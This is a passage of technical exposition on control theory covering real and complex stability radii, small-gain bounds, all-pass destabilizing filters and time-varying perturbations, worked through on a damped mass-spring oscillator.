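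The parameter γ rescales the imaginary part relative to the real part. A real Δ acts on the two parts separately and identically, so the rescaling leaves Δ unchanged but changes the singular values of N. Each γ therefore gives a valid lower bound, ‖Δ‖ ≥ 1/σ₂(N(γ)), and minimising σ₂ over γ gives the largest of these bounds. Values of γ above 1 are unnecessary because γ and 1/γ give the same singular values. At γ = 1, every singular value of G appears twice, so σ₂ equals ‖G(iω)‖ and the bound equals the one for complex perturbations.

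This argument shows only that no smaller real Δ can work. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a real Δ of exactly this size exists, in a proof that a reviewer describes as long and involved. The proof uses a classical theorem on approximating a matrix by one of lower rank, and it includes a procedure for constructing the worst Δ. Genin and colleagues note that this Δ usually has rank two, whereas the complex worst case needs only rank one.

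### Checking the formula on the oscillator

When G is a single complex number g + ih, N(γ) is a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant g² + h². If h is not zero, the entry h/γ makes the largest singular value grow without limit as γ tends to zero. The product of the two singular values is always g² + h², so σ₂ tends to zero. Hence μ(ω) = 0, and no real Δ puts an eigenvalue at that frequency. If h = 0, then μ(ω) = |g|. The real stability radius therefore depends only on the frequencies where G(iω) is real.

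For the oscillator, G(iω) = 1/(1 − ω² + 0.2iω) is real only at ω = 0, where it equals 1. The formula therefore gives r_R = 1, which agrees with the direct calculation. At the resonance peak, G is about 0.5 − 5i, so the displacement lags the force by nearly a quarter of a cycle. A component that multiplies the displacement by a real number cannot make up this lag, so the resonance does not reduce r_R.

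The gap between the radii depends on the damping. For x'' + 2ζx' + x = w, where ζ is the damping ratio, the real radius is 1 for every positive ζ. The complex radius is the minimum of √((1 − ω²)² + 4ζ²ω²), which lies at ω² = 1 − 2ζ² when ζ is below 1/√2. Hence

r_C = 2ζ√(1 − ζ²) and r_R/r_C = 1/(2ζ√(1 − ζ²))

For the oscillator with ζ = 0.1, the real stability radius is 5.03 times the complex one. This ratio is 50 at ζ = 0.01 and grows without limit as the damping approaches zero. When ζ is 1/√2 or more, there is no resonance peak and the two radii are equal.

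The real radius of 1 also depends on the component seeing only the displacement. Suppose that it receives the velocity as well, as a network with access to the full state would. Then Δ = [d₁, d₂] and the eigenvalues solve

λ² + (0.2 − d₂)λ + 1 − d₁ = 0

Now d₂ = 0.2 cancels the damping, so the real radius drops from 1 to 0.2, while the complex radius drops only from 0.199 to 0.141. The formula gives the same real radius. At ω = 1, G is the column [−5i; 5], and the columns of N(γ) are perpendicular, with lengths 5√(1 + 1/γ²) and 5√(1 + γ²). The second length is σ₂, which tends to 5 as γ → 0, so the real radius is 1/5 = 0.2.

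### Computing the real radius

At a fixed frequency, the function to be minimised over γ has only one local minimum, so any standard search will find it unless the infimum lies at γ → 0. An explicit formula covers that case when the imaginary part of G has rank one, as in the example with two measurements. The search over frequencies is harder, because μ(ω) can jump where the imaginary part of G vanishes. For the original oscillator, μ is 1 at ω = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so a sweep starting at ω = 0.01 would give an infinite radius.

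*Robust Stabilization of Linear Time-Delay Systems via the Optimization of Real Stability* (Michiels, Plomteux and Roose, 2005) explains when to expect such jumps. With one unknown real parameter, each eigenvalue follows a curve as the parameter changes, and these curves cross the imaginary axis only at isolated frequencies. With several parameters, eigenvalues can also cross at neighbouring frequencies, so μ is usually continuous, with zero as an exception. Eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so an isolated real eigenvalue stays real under a small real perturbation and can cross the imaginary axis only at zero. A search should therefore always test ω = 0 separately.

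*On the Computation of the Real Stability Radius* shows that the frequency search can be limited to a finite interval, and its numerical experiments suggest that this interval is often reasonably small. Freitag and Spence's algorithm in *A new approach for calculating the real stability radius* adapts the Hamiltonian test by adding γ as a parameter. For systems with many states but few inputs and outputs, *Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (Aliyev, 2021) replaces A with a small matrix whose transfer function matches G and its first two derivatives at a trial frequency. The method finds the worst frequency of the small system, adds the same matching conditions at that frequency, and repeats. Aliyev proves quadratic convergence near a smooth solution, assuming that the method converges. A search that settles on the wrong peak overestimates the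 radius, so a certificate based on it could accept a destabilizing perturbation.

### Positive systems

The two radii coincide for loops in which no quantity can become negative, such as chemical concentrations or levels in connected tanks. A linear system q' = Aq is positive if a state with no negative entries never acquires one. This is the case exactly when the entries of A off its diagonal are all zero or more. Hinrichsen and Plischke restate a theorem of Hinrichsen and Son: if A is stable and has this form, and B and C have no negative entries, then

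r_C = r_R = 1/‖CA⁻¹B‖

The reason is visible in the response to a brief push, Ce^(At)B, which has no negative entries either. The transfer function is a weighted sum of this response over time:

G(iω) = ∫ Ce^(At)B e^(−iωt) dt, from t = 0 onward

At ω = 0 all the contributions add up. At any other frequency the factor e^(−iωt) gives them different phases, so they partly cancel, and no entry of G(iω) can be larger in magnitude than the same entry of G(0). The norm therefore peaks at ω = 0, where G is the real matrix −CA⁻¹B. The rank-one construction of the worst Δ then uses only real vectors, so Δ is real.

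For such a loop, the small-gain bound is already the exact limit for constant real components, so computing the real radius separately would not improve it. The oscillator is not positive, since its spring contributes an off-diagonal entry of −1 and its displacement changes sign.

### Small radii with eigenvalues far from the boundary

The eigenvalues of a matrix can lie well to the left of the imaginary axis while its radii are tiny. Take

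A = [[−1, 100], [0, −1]]

and let Δ change any entry, so that B = C = I. Both eigenvalues are −1. Putting 0.01 in the lower left corner changes them to 0 and −2, so this small perturbation already destabilises the system. The system is positive, so both radii equal 1/‖A⁻¹‖, which is just under 0.01. Without the entry of 100, both radii would be 1.

The matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For a normal matrix with B = C = I, the complex radius is the distance from the imaginary axis to the nearest eigenvalue. For a non-normal matrix, the radius can be far smaller, and you cannot tell whether it is from the eigenvalues alone.

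Non-normal systems can also move a long way from equilibrium before they settle. Started from (0, 1), the first state of this example follows 100te^(−t) and climbs to 36.8 before it decays. Hinrichsen and Plischke warn that such excursions can bring nonlinear terms into play, which then drive the system away for good, so that the region of attraction is extremely thin. Adding the square of the first state to the second equation illustrates this:

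q₁' = −q₁ + 100q₂, q₂' = −q₂ + q₁²

The system now has a second equilibrium at (0.01, 0.0001), so the origin's region of attraction ends within about 0.01 of the origin in that direction. With a coupling of 1 instead of 100, the second equilibrium would be at (1, 1).

Designing a controller for the fastest possible decay can make the closed loop less robust. Michiels and colleagues tuned feedback for a system with three states and a delayed input. The setting with the fastest decay tolerated real changes to the system matrix of only 0.013. Maximising the real stability radius instead raised this tolerance to 0.045 but roughly halved the decay rate.

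However, a large radius does not rule out large transients, because it measures only how large a perturbation must be to make an eigenvalue unstable. *Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via the Performance Estimation Problem* (Couthures, Bianchin and Hendrickx, 2026) gives a two-state discrete-time loop in which a perturbation leaves both eigenvalues at zero but raises the worst-case cost over two steps from 2 to 3.25.

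### Local guarantees for a nonlinear component

The real radius directly covers only constant real matrices. If ‖Δ‖ < r_R, then A + BΔC is stable. Linearisation extends this to a smooth static component Δ(z) with Δ(0) = 0 and Jacobian J at zero. Near the equilibrium the loop behaves like q' = (A + BJC)q, so the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable if ‖J‖ < r_R. If loop shifting has moved a nominal Jacobian J₀ into A, the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable if the Jacobian error ‖J − J₀‖ is less than the real radius of the shifted loop.

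When the network and the plant are both known exactly, the radius is unnecessary because stability can be checked directly from the eigenvalues of A + BJC. The radius helps when J is known only to within some error, for instance because the network will be retrained or because it models a physical force whose true slope is uncertain. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2026) uses a condition of this kind, with the complex radius, for learned models that re-encode a robot's state so that its motion becomes nearly linear.

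The error here is in the slope, and it can be large even when the prediction error is small. The component 0.001 sin(2000x) never produces a force larger than 0.001, but its slope at zero is 2, which makes the oscillator's equilibrium unstable. The effect is small in this case because the mass comes to rest within 0.001 of zero.

The guarantee is also only local. The component x³ passes the test, but the mass runs away if it starts at rest at 1.1. Keeping the gain of Δ below r_R everywhere is not enough in general either. Hinrichsen and Plischke report many examples in which a time-varying real Δ destabilises a loop while its gain stays below r_R.

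Linearisation could also be too pessimistic, if the nonlinear system stayed stable under perturbations that destabilise its linear approximation. Paice and Wirth (1998), in *Analysis of the local robustness of stability for flows*, studied this for systems of the form

x' = f₀(x) + u₁f₁(x) + … + uₘfₘ(x)

where the u's are unknown constants and every f is zero at the equilibrium, so that the perturbation cannot move it. Paice and Wirth prove that the smallest perturbation that destroys exponential stability always has the size of the linear real radius. Asymptotic stability can survive larger perturbations, because it allows slower convergence, but for all except special linearisations the two limits coincide. Paice and Wirth (1997), in *Analysis of the local robustness of stability for maps*, reach the same conclusion in discrete time.

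A family of matrices from Wirth, in *A linearization principle for robustness with respect to time-varying perturbations*, can be turned into one of the exceptions by adding a cubic term:

x₁' = dx₂ − x₁³, x₂' = −dx₁ − (2 − d)x₂, with d = ½ + u

The linear part has trace d − 2 and determinant d². At u = −½ the determinant is zero, so an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis and the linear radius is ½. But the eigenvalue only touches the axis, and for slightly larger or smaller u it is in the left half-plane. At u = −½ the first equation is x₁' = −x₁³, whose solutions still converge to zero, though slowly. Asymptotic stability therefore lasts until |u| reaches 3/2. With +x₁³ in place of −x₁³, asymptotic stability would fail at |u| = ½, even though the linear part is the same.

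A small change to the system removes this exception. Adding −0.01x₁ to the first equation keeps the eigenvalue from touching the axis, and the linear radius rises from 0.5 to 1.51.

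## Perturbations that attain the small-gain bound

The smallest constant that destabilises the oscillator is 0.02 + 0.198i, but a physical component cannot multiply a displacement by a complex number. Proving that 0.199 is the best possible limit for physical components therefore requires a component with real inputs and outputs and a gain of exactly 0.199 that keeps the mass from settling. A linear filter with one internal state is enough, and a similar construction works for every stable G of the form C(sI − A)⁻¹B. *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design* (Glenn and Reid, 2026) gives explicit formulas, based on a proof in the textbook *Robust and Optimal Control* by Zhou, Doyle and Glover.

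### Building the filter

We start with the case of one input and one output. Let ω₀ be the frequency at which |G(iω)| peaks, and let c = 1/G(iω₀), so that |c| = 1/‖G‖. Any Δ with Δ(iω₀) = c puts a closed-loop pole at iω₀, as the complex constant did. We therefore need a stable filter with real coefficients that equals c at ω₀ and has gain at most |c| at every other frequency.

If c is real, the constant Δ = c will do. Otherwise, use an all-pass filter, which shifts a sinusoid in time without changing its size:

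Δ(s) = ±|c|(s − α)/(s + α), with α > 0

At s = iω the numerator and denominator of the fraction have the same magnitude, so |Δ(iω)| = |c| at every frequency and the gain is exactly 1/‖G‖. The only pole is −α, so the filter is stable. The phase of the fraction at ω₀ is 180° − 2 arctan(ω₀/α), which takes every value between 0° and 180° as α varies. The minus sign covers the other half of the circle. For positive ω₀, the sign in front is the sign of Im c, and with that same sign in the denominator

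α = ω₀|Im c|/(|c| ± Re c)

For the oscillator, ω₀ = 0.990 and c = 0.02 + 0.198i. The sign is positive, and α = 0.196/0.219 = 0.895. Hence

Δ(s) = 0.199(s − 0.895)/(s + 0.895)

The closed-loop poles are the solutions of Δ(s)G(s) = 1, or

(s² + 0.2s + 1)(s + 0.895) − 0.199(s − 0.895) = 0

Multiplying out gives s³ + 1.095s² + 0.980s + 1.073, which factors into (s² + 0.98)(s + 1.095). Two poles therefore lie on the imaginary axis at ±0.990i, and the third is at −1.095.

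In mechanical terms, c means that the filter applies a force of 0.02x + 0.2x' when x oscillates at frequency 0.990, because multiplying x by 0.198i at that frequency is the same as multiplying the velocity x' by 0.2. This force cancels the damping and 2 per cent of the stiffness, leaving x'' + 0.98x = 0, so the oscillation never dies out. A component that applied 0.2x' at every frequency would also cancel the damping, but its gain from displacement to force would grow without limit as the frequency increased. The all-pass filter, by contrast, produces the damaging force only at the frequency where it is needed.

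In the time domain the filter is

p' = −0.895p + 1.79x, w = 0.199(x − p)

where p is its internal state. A weaker copy of it also shows that the limit on amplification from the small-gain theorem is exact. With the gain reduced to δ, the loop amplifies an outside force at frequency 0.990 by the full 1/(0.199 − δ).

This filter is a counterexample to any guarantee that allows a gain above 0.199 and covers all stable linear components. For example, the same filter with a gain of 0.205 would refute a claim that 0.21 is safe. The filter would also refute that claim for a perturbation class that includes recurrent networks with linear units, since one such unit can implement the two equations above.

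The filter does not show that a particular network will destabilize the loop if its gain exceeds the bound. For example, the component 0.5 sin x has a gain 2.5 times the bound, and its loop is stable. A feedforward network whose only input is the present displacement cannot implement the filter, because it has no memory and so cannot shift an oscillation in time. For a class of only such networks, 0.199 is still a valid limit, but the filter does not show that it is the largest one.

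### Several channels

With several inputs and outputs, the number c becomes the rank-one matrix vu*/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of G(iω₀) and u and v are its singular vectors. Glenn and Reid turn this matrix into a real filter one entry at a time. They choose an all-pass filter for each entry of v and for the complex conjugate of each entry of u, stack these into vectors a(s) and b(s), and set

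Δ(s) = a(s)b(s)ᵀ/σ

At ω₀ this equals the required matrix. The entries of a and b keep the same magnitudes at all frequencies, so both vectors always have length one and the gain of Δ is 1/σ = 1/‖G‖.

Suppose the component acting on the oscillator sees both displacement and velocity. The complex radius is then 0.141 and the peak moves to ω₀ = 0.995. The construction gives one filter for the displacement and another for the velocity:

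Δ(s) = [0.1001(s − 0.946)/(s + 0.946), 0.0996(39.5 − s)/(39.5 + s)]

At frequencies near 1, the second filter is almost the constant 0.1, so it returns about a tenth of the velocity as a force. This force cancels half of the damping, and the displacement filter cancels the other half. Each filter needs a gain of only about 0.1, and their combined gain is √(0.1001² + 0.0996²) = 0.141. This is why the extra measurement lowers the bound by a factor of about √2.

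If G passes part of its input straight through, |G(iω)| may approach the norm only as ω grows. No finite ω₀ then attains the norm, but the same construction at a high enough frequency comes as close to the bound as desired.

### At exactly the minimal size

A component of gain 1/‖G‖ can move a closed-loop pole to the imaginary axis but never past it. A pole beyond the axis would have crossed it at a smaller gain, which the small-gain theorem rules out. With a pole on the axis, the linear loop is only marginally stable. The mass in the example keeps swinging at constant amplitude, so a push with finite signal energy produces a motion with infinite signal energy.

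If the plant is nonlinear, its equilibrium may survive. Glenn and Reid use a system that is equivalent to

x'' + x' + x'³ + x = w

with a component that sees the velocity. The linearised transfer function is s/(s² + s + 1), which peaks at ω = 1 with the real value 1. The minimal Δ is therefore the constant 1, so w = x'. This cancels the linear friction and leaves x'' + x'³ + x = 0. With V = ½(x² + x'²), the rate of change is V' = −x'⁴. The cubic friction still removes energy whenever the mass moves, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, even though the linearised loop swings for ever. With the cubic term's sign reversed, the equilibrium would be unstable.

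A slightly larger gain removes the ambiguity. Glenn and Reid prove that (1 + ε)Δ makes the equilibrium unstable for every sufficiently small ε > 0, whether the plant is linear or nonlinear. Their proof follows the eigenvalue λ(s) of Δ(s)G(s) that equals 1 at s = iω₀. The norm of Δ(s)G(s) never exceeds 1 in the right half-plane, so |λ(s)| cannot exceed 1 there either. This bound also makes λ differentiable at iω₀, although eigenvalues of transfer functions are not always differentiable. Since |λ| reaches its maximum at iω₀, on the edge of the half-plane, λ must fall as s moves to the right, and Glenn and Reid show that its slope there, −κ, is strictly negative. When the gain is raised by a factor of 1 + ε, a closed-loop pole occurs where λ(s) = 1/(1 + ε). This value is slightly less than 1, so the pole lies about ε/κ to the right of the imaginary axis.

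For the oscillator and its all-pass filter, κ is 11.0. Raising the filter's gain by 5 per cent therefore moves the poles about 0.0045 to the right, and the amplitude of the oscillation doubles roughly every 150 time units, or 24 cycles. The theorem covers only small increases, but here the Routh–Hurwitz test on the cubic polynomial shows that every gain above 0.199 makes the loop unstable.

A system with an unstable equilibrium can still have bounded motion. In the example with cubic friction, a component of 1 + ε gives V' = x'²(ε − x'²). The mass gains energy when it moves slowly and loses energy when it moves fast, so it settles into a steady oscillation with an amplitude of about √(4ε/3), or 0.12 for ε = 0.01.

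The result still implies that, for a smooth nonlinear plant with linearisation G, no gain bound above 1/‖G‖ guarantees even local stability for all stable linear components that satisfy it.

### Exactness for several components

The rank-one matrix that attains the plain bound usually mixes channels, which separate components cannot do. In the earlier example with M = [[0, 10], [0.05, 0]], the plain bound was 0.1, and the Δ that attains it maps the input of the first component to the output of the second. If the components are separate, this Δ is not in the class, so the plain bound is not tight. Constant gains of √2 in both components make the gain around the loop exactly 0.5 × 2 = 1, so they attain the scaled bound of √2.

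*Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2014) reviews the case where the components are constant complex matrices. The scaled test is exact for every M when there are at most three matrices. With four or more, it can be conservative, and there is in general no bound on how conservative. Computing the exact limit is NP-hard. An analyst who treats every neuron of a network as a separate component has far more than three, so the scaled test can be conservative there.

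As Lall noted, the test is exact if each component may be any linear operator, including one that changes with time. This result is for constant scales, meaning one fixed scale per component for all frequencies. *Robust Stability Under Mixed Time Varying, Time Invariant and Parametric Uncertainty* (Paganini, 1995) credits it to Shamma (1994) and Megretski (1993, *Necessary and sufficient conditions of stability*), who worked independently.

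The proof scales the signals so that each component has a gain of at most one. Let w be a nonzero trial signal for the outputs of all the components, and let z = Mw be the inputs it produces. If zᵢ has at least as much energy as wᵢ, some operator of gain at most one can turn zᵢ back into wᵢ. If this holds for every i, w can persist in the loop without external input. Robust stability therefore requires that every nonzero trial signal make at least one of the differences ‖zᵢ‖² − ‖wᵢ‖² negative.

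Now play one trial signal and, after a long wait, another. A stable, time-invariant M has almost forgotten the first when the second arrives, so their energies simply add. By adjusting the strengths of the two signals, one can get as close as desired to any weighted average of their lists of differences. Apart from points on its edge, the set of possible lists is therefore convex, an observation that Ball and colleagues credit to Megretski and Treil. A convex set that keeps clear of the region where all entries are zero or positive lies on one side of a plane. So there are positive weights pᵢ with

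Σ pᵢ(‖zᵢ‖² − ‖wᵢ‖²) < 0 for every nonzero trial signal

and this is the scaled small-gain condition, with pᵢ the square of the i-th scale. Robust stability thus implies that suitable scales exist.

If there are no such scales, the same steps produce a destabilising operator. Ball and colleagues find unit-energy trial signals that the loop returns with smaller and smaller errors, place them in successive time intervals, and use a different operator in each interval. The combined operator still has a gain of at most one, but the loop can turn arbitrarily small disturbances into signals of unit energy. Within an interval, this operator may use inputs that have not yet arrived. Paganini's version avoids this by using persistent sinusoids and components that respond only to past inputs.

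### Components that move energy between frequencies

Paganini illustrates the result with two filters in a loop whose gains peak at different frequencies. A concrete pair in discrete time, with input v and output y, is

G₁: y(k+1) = ½y(k) + ½v(k)
G₂: y(k+1) = −½y(k) − ½v(k)

The filter G₁ has a gain of 1 for a constant signal and ⅓ for a signal that alternates in sign at each step. These gains are reversed for G₂. An uncertain component follows each filter. If both components are time-invariant, a sinusoid keeps its frequency around the loop, so the two filters together multiply its amplitude by at most ⅓. The loop therefore tolerates a gain of up to √3 ≈ 1.73 in each component, and the constants √3 and −√3 attain this limit.

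If the components may vary with time, the limit drops to 1. This happens when both multiply their input by (−1)^k. A constant signal of 1 passes through G₁ unchanged, and the first component turns it into an alternating signal. G₂ passes that signal unchanged, and the second component turns it back into the constant 1. The signal never dies away because each filter receives it at the frequency that filter attenuates least. The scaled test with constant scales gives exactly this limit. If the scales may vary with frequency, the test gives 1.73.

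The frequency-dependent version therefore allows too much gain for components that vary quickly. Poolla and Tikku (1995), in *Robust performance against time-varying structured perturbations*, showed that it is exact for linear components that vary arbitrarily slowly. They measure the rate of variation by comparing the output when a signal is delayed one step before it enters the component with the output when it is delayed one step afterwards. The two outputs are the same for a time-invariant component but have opposite signs for multiplication by (−1)^k, which gives it a rate of 2, the highest possible. A slowly varying component can move power only between neighbouring frequencies. In the example, any gain below 1.73 is safe if the components vary slowly enough, but a gain of 1 is already too high for the alternating ones.

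Paganini extends the exact analysis to mixtures of time-varying, time-invariant and constant components. The test examines the loop at several frequencies together and lets only the time-varying components carry signals from one frequency to another. In one of his examples, two time-varying gains share the loop with a third component that appears in both filters. The smallest destabilising combination has size 1 if the third component is a time-invariant dynamic system, and 1.26 if it is a real constant. The dynamic system can equal 1 at one frequency and −1 at another, so it can take the worst-case value for each filter, whereas a constant has the same value at every frequency.

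For constant real components, a second set of matrices can make the scaled test less conservative. Meinsma, Iwasaki and Fu show in *When Is (D,G)-Scaling Both Necessary and Sufficient* that this refined test is also exact for a class of time-varying linear components, so its limit may be too low when the components are constant.

Arbitrary time variation is an extreme assumption for a trained network with fixed weights. Paganini describes it as very crude information, equivalent to a limit on the norm of one signal relative to another. The assumption suits a controller that changes its own gains while running. *Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection* (2024) applies the scaled test to a loop with model uncertainty and a time-varying linear block.

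### Converse theorems for time-varying plants

*Robust stability analysis of time-varying systems using time-varying quadratic forms* (Shamma, 1995) gives a new proof that a time-varying linear plant with several time-varying uncertainties is robustly stable if and only if a scaled small-gain condition holds asymptotically.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, allow the unknown component to be nonlinear. The known plant is still linear and consists of a time-invariant G between two invertible, possibly time-varying linear operators of gain 1. An example is the oscillator with a displacement sensor whose sign flips on a fixed schedule. They prove that a single finite limit on amplification holds for all components with gain up to r if and only if the plant's gain is below 1/r. The oscillator's bound therefore stays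 at 0.199 with the flipping sensor. This can also be seen directly, because a component can undo the flips and then act as the all-pass filter.

Their proof of necessity does not construct a worst component. Suppose that such an amplification limit exists. A theorem known as the lossless S-procedure then combines the limit on amplification and the limit on the component's gain into a single inequality with one positive multiplier μ. Setting the outside signals to zero leaves

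‖w‖² + ‖Gw‖² ≤ μ(‖w‖² − r²‖Gw‖²) for every w

Rearranging shows that ‖G‖² is at most (μ − 1)/(1 + μr²), which is less than 1/r².

Khong and van der Schaft remark that a full state-space version of their results seems to be non-trivial. For nonlinear plants, Glenn and Reid's theorem gives a converse only near the equilibrium. The reverse problem, finding the smallest stable perturbation that stabilises an unstable loop, is harder still. In *Robust Instability Radius for Networked Dynamical Systems*, Hara, Hori and colleagues (2026) obtain in general only a lower bound from the small-gain argument, and need extra conditions to make it exact.

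Khong and van der Schaft also prove a converse for components known only to be passive, meaning that they never give back more energy than they have received. A robot that must be stable in contact with any passive environment must itself be passive and dissipate some energy at the point of contact. In their example, the robot is a mass with friction coefficient d, which a controller could make negative, and the environment is a spring with losses s ≥ 0. Stability for every such s requires d > 0. If d were slightly negative, the mass would remain stable against a spring with enough loss but would oscillate with growing amplitude against a lossless one.

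## How the kind of component changes the gain a loop tolerates

The filter that destabilizes the oscillator at its small-gain bound of 0.199 needs memory, which a trained feedforward network lacks. If the network's only input is the displacement, the oscillator may therefore tolerate a much larger gain from the network.

### A real gain that varies with time

Consider first a component that has no memory but can change while it runs, such as a controller that adjusts its own gain. It applies the force w = δ(t)x, where δ(t) is real and stays between −γ and γ. The mass then obeys

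x'' + 0.2x' + (1 − δ(t))x = 0

so the component moves the stiffness of the spring between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Polar coordinates, x = r cos θ and x' = r sin θ, show which choice of δ is worst. For any γ below 0.99 the state always turns clockwise, and per radian of turn ln r changes by

(δ sin θ cos θ − 0.2 sin²θ)/(1 + 0.2 sin θ cos θ − δ cos²θ)

The derivative of this expression with respect to δ is sin θ cos θ divided by the square of the denominator, so it has the same sign as xx'. Growth is therefore greatest if δ = γ while the mass moves away from zero and δ = −γ while it moves back, so δ changes sign whenever x or x' is zero. Since this rule gives the most growth at every angle, no other δ(t) can give more over a full turn.

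In mechanical terms, the spring is soft as the mass moves out, so the mass travels further, and stiff as the mass moves back, so it returns faster.

The growth is easy to calculate. If the mass leaves zero at speed v, the equation with stiffness 1 − γ brings it to a stop after a time t₁ at distance v·exp(−0.1t₁)/√(1 − γ). The stiffer spring then brings it back to zero in a time t₂, and it arrives with a speed of √(1 + γ)·exp(−0.1t₂) times that distance. Over the half-cycle, which takes T = t₁ + t₂, the speed is multiplied by

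√((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) · exp(−0.1T)

The two times are t₁ = arctan(10ω₁)/ω₁ and t₂ = (π − arctan(10ω₂))/ω₂, where ω₁ = √(0.99 − γ) and ω₂ = √(0.99 + γ). The factor equals 1 at γ = 0.311, where t₁ is 1.76 and t₂ is 1.45. The speed falls by about 1% each half-cycle at γ = 0.3 and rises by about 4% at γ = 0.35.

At the limit, the stiffness alternates between 0.689 and 1.311. Either value, held constant, gives a stable oscillator whose eigenvalues have real part −0.1, so checking the eigenvalues at every instant would reveal no problem.

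Making the component nonlinear as well does not lower the limit. If |Δ(x, t)| ≤ γ|x|, then along any motion the force equals δ(t)x for some δ(t) between −γ and γ, so the calculation above covers this case.

### A fixed function of the displacement

Now let the force be w = Δ(x), where Δ is continuous, does not change with time and satisfies |Δ(x)| ≤ γ|x| for some γ below 1. Such a force has a potential energy, so the energy function used earlier for x³ takes the general form

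V = ½x'² + ½x² − ∫Δ(s) ds, with the integral from 0 to x

As before, V' = −0.2x'². The integral is at most ½γx², so V is at least ½x'² + ½(1 − γ)x². Since V never increases, the motion stays bounded from every starting state when γ is below 1. The mass can then remain at rest only where Δ(x) = x, which means x = 0, so it always settles there.

At γ = 1, a constant gain can cancel the spring, so the limit for fixed functions is exactly 1, the same as the real stability radius.

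The energy function can also be used when an outside force f acts on the mass, in which case V' = −0.2x'² + x'f. If the mass starts at rest at zero, integrating this gives ‖x'‖ ≤ 5‖f‖, whatever the function Δ. Multiplying the equation of motion by x and doing a similar calculation shows that the displacement also has finite energy, although its bound grows as γ approaches 1.

### Why the limits differ

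Each of the three limits depends on how much work the component can do on the mass. When the mass swings with amplitude X at a frequency near 1, friction removes about 0.2πX², or 0.63X², of energy per cycle, and the component must supply the same amount to keep the mass swinging.

| Component with gain at most γ | Most work per cycle | Stable for γ below |
|---|---|---|
| Any stable dynamic system | πγX² | 0.199 |
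| Real gain that varies with time | 2γX² | 0.311 |
| Fixed function of the displacement | 0 | 1 |

A component with memory can keep its force in step with the velocity, pushing hardest when the mass moves fastest. Without memory, the force must be a multiple of the present displacement, so it is zero when the mass passes through the centre at top speed. This reduces the most work the component can do to 2/π of its value with memory. Equating the work with the friction loss gives gain limits of 0.2 and 0.314 for the first two rows, close to the exact values. A fixed function of displacement removes on the return journey exactly the energy it supplied on the way out, so it can never make up for friction and can only destabilise the loop by overcoming the spring.

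The right row for a network depends on its inputs as well as its weights. If the network also receives the velocity, and its output still never exceeds γ|x|, it can compute γ|x| sign(x'), at least approximately. This is the worst switching rule, so the limit falls from 1 to 0.311 even though the weights never change. If the output may be as large as γ√(x² + x'²), the worst function applies the full force in the direction of motion, and the same polar calculation gives a limit of 0.157. This is below the limit of 0.2 for constant gains on the two inputs, and just above the small-gain bound of 0.141. A network that reads the displacement from a camera image also falls outside the last row if changes in lighting alter its output while the mass is in the same place.

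For some loops, the kind of component does not change the tolerated gain. If the component receives only the velocity, a constant gain of 0.2 cancels the friction. This is also the small-gain bound, so all three limits are 0.2. Colonius and Kliemann (1997), in *Robustness of time-varying systems*, likewise find that a constant is the worst perturbation for an oscillator with uncertain damping.

### Time-varying stability radii

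The value 0.311 is an example of the time-varying stability radius that Colonius and Kliemann (1990) introduced in *Stability radii and Lyapunov exponents*. This radius is the smallest bound on a real perturbation at which some permitted δ(t) gives a Lyapunov exponent of zero or more. A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run exponential growth rate of a solution, the time-varying counterpart of the real part of an eigenvalue. In general the radius has no formula, and computing it requires solving an optimal control problem numerically for each trial bound.

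Colonius and Kliemann's main example is the oscillator x'' + 2ζx' + (1 + u(t))x = 0, with damping ratio ζ. For small ζ, the time-varying radius is about πζ, or about 1.6 times the complex radius. Their 1997 paper gives about 0.405 as the damping ratio at which the time-varying radius reaches 1. From that ratio upwards, a switching u(t) destabilises the oscillator at no smaller a gain than the constant u = −1, which cancels the spring. The half-cycle calculation shows that this is because, at γ = 1, the mass moves outwards with no spring force, and above this damping ratio it loses too much speed for the stiff spring to restore.

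The worst δ(t) below the threshold is piecewise constant, with two switches per half-cycle that must be synchronised with the motion of the mass. Colonius and Kliemann note that faster switching may stabilise a system. If δ switches between γ and −γ many times during one swing, the mass responds mostly to the average stiffness, which is 1.

They also compute the largest bound on the size of δ for which a single quadratic Lyapunov function can prove stability. For the oscillator, this equals the complex radius, 0.199. For bounds between 0.199 and 0.311, the loop is stable under every time-varying gain within the bound, but no single quadratic function can prove it. A program that searches only for quadratic functions therefore cannot certify a bound above 0.199, even if the user tells it that the component has no memory.

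The choice of perturbation class can also change which controller looks best. In *The Spectrum and Eigenspace Structure of Linear Uncertain Systems*, Colonius and Kliemann study a system with an adjustable feedback gain b, which is equivalent to

x'' + 2(b − 0.25)x' + (1.0625 − 0.5b + u(t))x = 0

For constant u, the tolerance approaches its highest value, 0.9375, as b falls towards 0.25. But the damping vanishes at b = 0.25, so almost any time-varying u of the right frequency destabilises the system. The best setting against time-varying u is about b = 0.59, where the tolerance is 0.77. A designer who relies on a quadratic Lyapunov function would choose b = 0.77 and could certify a tolerance of about 0.66 (Colonius and Kliemann give 0.67).

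A random δ(t) is usually less harmful than the worst one, since it is not timed to the mass's motion. In the 1990 paper, Colonius and Kliemann let δ(t) be γ times the cosine of a randomly wandering angle and compute numerically the γ at which the oscillations start to grow. For light damping, this tolerance lies between the time-varying radius and 1, and increases like the square root of the damping. For heavy damping, it exceeds 1. But if the perturbation may be any stationary random process, the tolerance is only the time-varying radius, because a periodic worst case with a random starting phase is such a process.

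The plant can change with time too, for example as a spring ages. In *On Stability Radii of Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, Ilchmann and Mareels (2001) freeze the plant at each moment and calculate its complex radius. They prove that a bound on these frozen radii carries over to the changing plant if the plant varies slowly enough and the bound still holds after every eigenvalue is shifted slightly to the right. This extra margin is necessary. For example, the system x' = (−x + w)/(1 + t), with w = Δx, has a frozen radius of 1 at every moment, but even without Δ its state decays only like 1/(1 + t), which is slower than any exponential.

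Combining plants that vary quickly can be worse still. Hinrichsen, Ilchmann and Pritchard (1989), in *Robustness of Stability of Time-Varying Linear Systems*, note that two scalar periodic systems can each have a radius of 1 while the pair has a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The perturbation can couple the two systems and pass the signal to whichever is growing at the time.

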